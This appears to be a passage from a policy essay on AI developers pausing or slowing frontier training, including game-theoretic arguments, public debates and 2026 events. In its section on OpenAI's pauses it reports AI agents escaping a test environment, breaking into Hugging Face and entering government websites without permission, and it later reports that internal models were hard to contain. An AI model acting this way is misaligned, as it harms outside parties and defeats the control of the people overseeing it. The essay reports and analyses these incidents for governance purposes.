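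A company that stops for good sends the clearest message but gives up its influence. A rival that puts c at 20 will also stop, since it expects 60 from stopping and 56 from racing on alone. If the rival puts c at 10, it expects 66 from racing on alone, so it will continue. But if the first company will resume unless its rival stops too, the rival that puts c at 10 has to choose between 60 and a renewed race worth little more than 50. It then has a reason to stop, provided it believes the first company would carry out its threat to resume and would notice any later cheating.

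The first lab to pause may also lose staff. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an AI safety forum, warns that employees who want to keep building stronger models could leave and speed up a competitor, or secretly break the pause from inside. It suggests giving them early notice and other projects, or even several years of paid leave.

A short pause isn't strong evidence of good faith, because a company that only wanted to lure its rival into stopping could accept one too. The rival learns more from whether the company starts again once both have stopped, since a company that puts c at 10 has a reason to and one that puts it at 20 doesn't.

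Rivals learn even less from a promise to stop if others do, because a company can make one without giving anything up. Two companies can both keep this promise while racing forever, since neither has stopped. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026 and calls it a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

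An older promise in OpenAI's Charter has a different trigger. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical condition. OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's chances and judge whether it was careful enough to deserve help. Outsiders could not easily show that the condition had been met.

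A joint agreement means nobody has to go first, but the risk returns if one side cheats. A company that stops as agreed while its rival secretly continues still expects 24, so an agreement that nobody can check is about as risky as stopping for good.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI developers could stop together, uses tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. It sets out four versions of the scheme:

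- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The paper treats antitrust law as a particular obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. A legal requirement to hold them back would avoid most of this problem but take longer to introduce.

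### Alexander and Irving

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay called "Against SURA", which stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his definition of SURA as the view that stopping alone and raising awareness is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". On this view, companies that take alignment seriously should stop whether or not others do, and their employees, including safety staff, should quit. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China carries on.

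Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. In his fallback, Plan C, the companies most worried about alignment would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before a less careful competitor overtook them. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA ruins this fallback, because if the careful companies stop or lose their best people and the race continues, the careless ones will win. SURA would make sense to someone who thought Plan C had almost no chance of producing an aligned system, but Alexander expects many of the good outcomes to come from Plan C.

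The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026). He objects that Alexander attacks the weakest kind of unilateral pause, which Alexander admits deep into the essay. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training.

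Irving thinks one company can define a pause more easily than several can agree on a common rule. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition later so that other companies and countries can join.

Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is easier to ask of a company than a pause. A company that promises to stop if its rivals do must later decide whether they have stopped, and whether stopping too would keep them from restarting. The evidence will be ambiguous and will depend on guesses about the rivals' strategy, and Irving thinks companies tend not to act on evidence like that.

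This is a good objection, but the same difficulty returns at the end of Irving's own pause, when the company has to decide whether anyone has followed. If it waits for proof before resuming, it stays paused while it is unsure, whereas a company that waits for proof before stopping keeps racing. Investors and staff would press it to read doubtful evidence as permission to restart. Announcing a restart date in advance would help. The company could, for example, promise to resume after 60 days unless a named rival had stopped.

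Alexander's worry about losing the lead is weaker against a 60-day pause than against a permanent one. It still matters, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a company that uses part of its lead waiting for rivals won't have that time at the end, when it matters most under Plan C. Irving's answer is to have staff do alignment work during the pause. If they can do that work as well then as they could later with a stronger model, the company wastes little of its lead. People who think the most useful safety research requires the most dangerous models will side with Alexander.

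Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C, despite its careful tone, amounts in practice to open racing. The people who follow the plan believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good ones, so they hurry to build it first. This is very close to Tan's saviour premium.

Alexander replied that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments. His second was for the most safety-minded companies to work out a pause among themselves, though he accepted that they might fail to agree (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). That second choice is close to what Irving wants, but the two disagree about whether one company should stop before the others have agreed to.

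### The call to slow down

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A day earlier, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told OpenAI staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

Amodei's essay proposed limiting the pace of AI development rather than halting it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

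His rivals backed him within a day, Martin recounts, and Altman committed OpenAI to accepting outside evaluators too. A few days later, Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before starting. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* also reports that Altman considered international coordination the clearest case for government help. Amodei was less sure that companies could do so much alone, and said some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

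The firm commitment in this exchange was to let evaluators in, and either company could withdraw it. Nobody promised to stop if the others did. Evaluators don't change what a company gains by winning, but they could make each company more confident that the others are being careful, which would help if the companies are in an assurance game. Martin thinks they see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a company in an assurance game would want the same assurance.

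The evaluators have had less access than the companies promised. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes this partly to trade secrets, which even a well-meaning company has reason to protect.

Martin also mentions Altman's statement that concern about safety would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. A delayed listing is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because outsiders can easily see it and it postpones a great deal of money, but it doesn't slow any training.

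The American and Chinese governments both refused. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing to China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had made that reading easy, because in the same essay where he proposed an eventual deal with Beijing, he also backed restrictions on selling it advanced chips and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. A government that receives both messages can't tell whether the other side is offering to stop or asking it to stay behind.

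### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for models it was preparing to release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* gives two causes. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. There was also early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety rules.

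During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the security of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Afterwards, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones continued. Altman called for common safety standards across the industry. No rival appears to have paused in response, and Meta was speeding up, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

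The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the Vietnamese news report *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất* (Báo Quảng Ninh), OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards. OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which agents went beyond their instructions, including one where they entered government websites without permission.

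On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard. It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a company should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company kept its frontier runs off the live internet when training resumed.

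Safety failures and warning signs forced both pauses. OpenAI had no reason to tie their length to what Google or Anthropic did, and it resumed training once it was satisfied. A rival learns from such a pause that OpenAI's systems were unsafe at the time, but not whether OpenAI would stop in return for a similar promise. This may even encourage the rival to go faster, because by Tan's reasoning, a company that has just watched a competitor lose control of its agents has more reason to think it is the safer of the two.

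Outsiders could check the cause of the first pause more easily than the pause itself. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but rivals had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its computers were doing in the following weeks. OpenAI also faced the ambiguous evidence Irving describes when judging other companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards.

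As a first step, OpenAI will publish how its models progress on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It wants companies to agree on capability thresholds based partly on that number. A company could then say exactly at what threshold it would stop and what it expected of others. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't name anyone to verify the thresholds or specify what would happen to a company that crossed one. Pachocki has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and leaves out gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

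### Anthropic's delay

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of its models, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work, much as Irving recommends.

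This is the closest any rival has come to following OpenAI, though Amodei did not present it as a response. He also did not say that it would last longer if others joined or end early if they didn't. Amodei hopes that good practice will spread because recruits and customers reward it, which he calls a race to the top.

It is hard to know how much Anthropic gave up because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, perhaps for other reasons, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a great sacrifice.

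In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often separated by a few months. Both may be right, since a company that releases a model late can lose customers even if the delay doesn't make the world much safer.

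Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later ones more capable. Lifland, whose organisation forecasts AI progress, thinks this would do more than the six-week delay. If a company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two months. The law would also bind rivals and reduce what a company gains by being first to a model that speeds up research.

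Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to think they couldn't. Only the first reason disappears if everyone pauses, so Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, he prefers continuing to a joint pause, and no amount of trust in Beijing or OpenAI would change his mind. At Davos in January, he agreed with Hassabis about a pause that every competitor joined, which suggests that he may support one.

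### Models kept inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think this can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

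A company that keeps a model internal protects the public from misuse and gives up the revenue from selling it, but it keeps the other reward for being first, which is using the model to build a better one. Rivals that read the Axios report learned that Anthropic and OpenAI were further ahead than their products suggested, which gives those rivals little reason to slow down. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither statement is a commitment that rivals could enforce.

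### What the White House asked for

President Trump refused a slowdown in mid-September, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 3 December) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

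As of 5 December, neither deadline has arrived. Missing one will be embarrassing for a company but not illegal. Outsiders will easily see whether the company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor has seen anything important.

The commitments don't require anyone to slow down, so they barely change the payoffs from racing, following and waiting. They could still make a later pause easier to start. Companies that already had auditors inside could agree to stop within weeks, but without them they would first spend months arguing about who should check. The Accord includes Meta, whose leaders did not back Amodei in September, but no Chinese company.

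### Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, after agreeing in September to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

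Even a written promise of this kind would be hard to check, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it still counts as involved. If both sides kept the promise, it would mainly reduce the chance of an attack by accident, which Schelling called P. The incident channel could do the same by letting a government ask questions before it acts on a false alarm. Neither the promise nor the channel changes what a country gains by reaching a decisive capability first or loses by coming second, and neither government has offered to slow down.

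Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This is close to Irving's limited pause, but with countries in place of companies. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will eventually need China's agreement.

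The pause would use up some of the US lead, and more of it if China prolonged the talks while its own developers caught up. The United States would have to decide beforehand how long it would wait, or judge during the talks whether China was bargaining or stalling.
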